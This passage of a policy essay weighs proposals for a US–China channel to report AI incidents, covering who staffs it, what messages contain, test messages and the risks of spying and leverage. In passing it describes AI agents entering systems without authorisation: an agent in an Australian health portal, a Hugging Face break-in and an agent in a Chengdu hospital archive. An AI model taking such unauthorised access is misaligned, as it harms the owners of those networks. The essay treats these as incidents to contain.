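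In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren (the Karson of Karson and Koh) propose regular meetings to accompany the line, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity staff. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, since China cancelled them during the Taiwan crisis of 2022 and resumed them only in 2024, but held them in November 2026 despite the dispute over chips.

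Liu Chong proposes that China and the United States start by agreeing on definitions. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report by Choi, describes the proposal, which Liu made just after the September summit. He wants the two countries to agree on when an AI system's independence becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He prefers responses that vary with the risk over fixed red lines, and says neither side needs to share core technology. His CICIR colleague Li Yan, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, supports notices of major incidents and joint exercises on extreme scenarios.

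| Proposal | Form | Who takes part | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | Agreement on incidents, plus a hotline | Governments, including armed forces | Notices of accidents, training runs and new military systems |
| Karson and Koh | Voluntary notification channel | Diplomats and civilian technical agencies | Technical facts, without attribution |
| Godek and Elmgren | Standing dialogue | Officials, companies, civilian and military cyber staff | Definitions, routine information, notices, reviews |
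| Liu Chong | Shared risk terms, then cooperation | Governments, companies and researchers | Common terms and thresholds |

### Who should be on the line?

**Two parties or many.** All four proposals in the table are for the United States and China only. The clearest success between rivals, the Russian ransomware arrests of 2022, came out of a two-party experts group. Two governments can also keep a secret more easily than many. If each recipient of a notice had a 2% chance of leaking it (an invented rate), the chance of a leak would be 2% with one recipient and about 68% if the notice went to the 56 other OSCE states (1 − 0.98⁵⁶). But the experts group closed within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, while the OSCE's directory, which no single member can switch off, is still running. A two-party line also leaves out victims elsewhere, such as Australia, whose health portal an OpenAI agent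 entered in June. The two governments could reduce this problem by also listing their AI contacts in the UN directory, which would give them a second route if one of them closed the first.

The emergency teams' record favours staffing the channel with technicians rather than diplomats, because technicians can check an address without having to trust the sender. Karson and Koh add that the existing US–China lines lack people who could judge what a described AI failure means. The American warning of October 2016 favours diplomats, because the White House wanted a formal channel that would show Moscow how serious it was, and an engineer could not have done that. Karson and Koh therefore suggest pairing a director from the State Department with a deputy from the AI testing centre. This would add a handover inside each government when hours matter. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic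 Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and authorise follow-through, an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

Karson and Koh leave the armed forces out of their channel because they expect military contacts to suffer more when relations worsen, as they did in 2022. Their design would repeat a problem from the 2015 cyber talks, where nobody could answer for the Chinese army. The military subgroup that Godek and Elmgren propose would help fix that. If Beijing cancelled it during a crisis, the civilian line could stay open, provided the two had separate staff and schedules.

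**Companies.** In the DigiNotar case, the emergency teams needed companies such as Microsoft to stop trusting the false certificates, which governments could not have done alone. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the new system will work. *Incident reporting* proposes a system that would let developers from both countries review voluntary, confidential reports without penalties for the sender. But China's flaw-reporting law, which led Microsoft to limit what it shares with Chinese firms, weighs against giving companies free use of the channel.

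The sharing might also be one-sided. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks. Companies could instead send facts to their own government's desk and give the other country a phone number to use only to ask a company to switch something off. An American firm would still need a legal assurance that answering such a call breaks no export rule, because lawyers slowed emergency teams over that question in 2022.

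### What should a message contain?

Karson and Koh say the channel is no place for attribution. The DigiNotar case supports them, since the teams contained the damage without settling who had caused it. But a notice that an American company's agent has entered a Chinese network is itself an attribution, and probably the most useful one the channel could carry, so the rule should exclude only accusations. Even that narrower rule faces a serious objection. Officials who suspect a deliberate attack will want to say so somewhere, and Washington lost the cyber working group in 2014 by saying so in public. Consultation after an incident, the fourth job on Godek and Elmgren's list, would give the two sides a private place to argue about blame some days later. Judging by the OSCE's unused consultations, a scheduled meeting may work better than one that an angry government has to request.

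In a later memo, IAPS, the institute where Karson and Koh work, recommends a standard text template. A template with fields for times, addresses and steps taken could save a round of messages, and text suits two governments that work in different languages and twelve or thirteen hours apart. But according to Michael Daniel, the Americans and Russians already had an agreed template in 2016, and the first American request to Moscow was still vague.

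Grading incidents is harder. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". The Australian case would probably not meet that definition, and the break-in at Hugging Face might not either. Both would meet Paul Triolo's suggested test, unauthorised access by an agent. Officials may wait years for their first real message if only grave events trigger a notice, but if any stray login does, they will send so many that nobody reads them carefully. A scale with several grades would help. The lowest-grade incidents could go into a monthly summary, and the highest, such as an agent inside nuclear command systems, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries, as Melanie Sisson told VOA. A sender will be tempted to grade its own failure too low, so the country whose network was hit should be able to raise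 the grade.

### What has to come first?

**Shared terms.** The OSCE states exchanged lists of national terms but gave up on common definitions, and their contact network grew anyway. This suggests that Liu's order, defining terms first, is wrong for a telephone line. That order better suits promises such as the 2015 pledge on commercial theft, whose wording let each government defend its own reading. The two sides could start with a page of examples that they agree to report. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, proposes three headings from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Negotiating a threshold for stopping training, as Liu suggests, could take years because each government would be deciding how fast the other's companies may advance.

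**Domestic reporting.** Triolo would put reporting rules for AI companies before the channel, and Lee and Hedlin call domestic reporting the more urgent question. Washington's late discovery of the Democratic National Committee break-in in 2016 supports them. Karson and Koh would build the channel and the domestic rules in parallel. Emergency teams partly support this approach, because they exchanged warnings for decades before laws such as Europe's set deadlines for companies. Waiting for domestic rules could also take a long time, since two American bills, an AI incident reporting act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator and cannot make companies use them.

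The drawback of the parallel approach is that governments will have little to send when the line opens, and one that hears nothing may suspect concealment. In the meantime, an official can look into a victim's question without a reporting law by telephoning the handful of companies that might own the agent. Washington could also collect voluntary reports and near misses alongside any mandatory reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines these options in nine case studies of safety-critical industries.

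**Regular test messages** find contacts that have gone dead because someone changed jobs or a mailbox closed. The OSCE and the UN run communication checks for this reason, and technicians reportedly tested the US–Russian voice line every day. If, for illustration, a contact had a 3% chance of going dead each month, the chance that it was dead after two years without a test would be about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Testing every six months and repairing any faults would keep that chance at or below about 17%, and monthly tests would keep it at 3%. Tests are much weaker evidence that the other side will be willing to answer, since China declined the balloon call of 2023 on a line that worked.

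Testing costs little money, but it gives either side an easy way to show displeasure by ignoring a message. Even an ignored test may be useful, since Washington would learn before a crisis that the line was closed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need "a habit of talking", and a test that only confirms an address does little to build one. The monthly summary of minor incidents would give the people at each end something substantive to read and ask about.

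### Could either side abuse it?

An AI incident channel could be used for spying. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favour AI talks because they would help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, took part in the 2015 cyber dialogue. A victim that asks about a server also reveals that it has detected the intruder and how long detection took.

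The best reply is to limit messages to what the other side can already see or needs in order to contain the damage, such as the times and account names in the Chengdu example. Excluding intelligence exchange, as Karson and Koh do, won't stop a recipient from learning things, but it gives the sender a polite reason to refuse further questions. Emergency teams have long accepted the remaining risk, because a hijacked server usually does more harm than the information revealed by asking about it. This reply is weaker for regular meetings, where an engineer who likes talking about testing methods might say too much, so each government would have to decide beforehand what its people may discuss.

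A government that knows the other values the channel can ask for concessions in return for keeping it open. Russia may have used its ransomware arrests in a similar way in 2022. Karson and Koh answer that neither government has a reason to use the channel as leverage if both fear AI accidents about equally, and they see signs that the two governments' fears are converging. A later sign came in November, when the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion.

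That answer depends on a balance nobody can measure, and Liu's proposal is already uneven because it demands that American companies take the lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that their best models are closed. One Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* wants a narrow agenda that includes incident reporting, and warns against using AI security as a pretext to restrict open-source models or cloud services. MacCarthy and Schonander would treat the talks as a regular exchange of information, without bargaining over what each side gives up in return for the other's actions.

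The two governments can also make the line less useful as leverage. It should be inexpensive and separate from the trade talks that currently house the dialogue. Karson and Koh want provisions on renewal, which could work against this because either side could demand concessions at each renewal date. An agreement that continues until one side leaves would avoid that problem. Washington should also be ready to let the line lapse rather than trade chips for it, since the other side could threaten to close a restored channel to win further concessions.

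An AI incident channel could give false reassurance in two ways. A state could report an attack as an accident to gain time, or a working channel could persuade people that a danger had passed. The second has a cyber precedent. In the lull after the 2015 agreement, American companies felt less need to complain about thefts, but one US agency later said the thefts had never stopped.

Honest reassurance is also valuable. Ruhl recounts that in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election, General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming. The fear was mistaken, and a call was probably the quickest way to say so. Officials can keep that benefit and limit the danger if they treat a notice as information about motive, which they can assess later, and never as a reason to delay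 defence. If Washington writes that the agent in the Chengdu hospital was a failed test, the hospital's engineers should still disconnect the archive, change every password and look for a second intruder.
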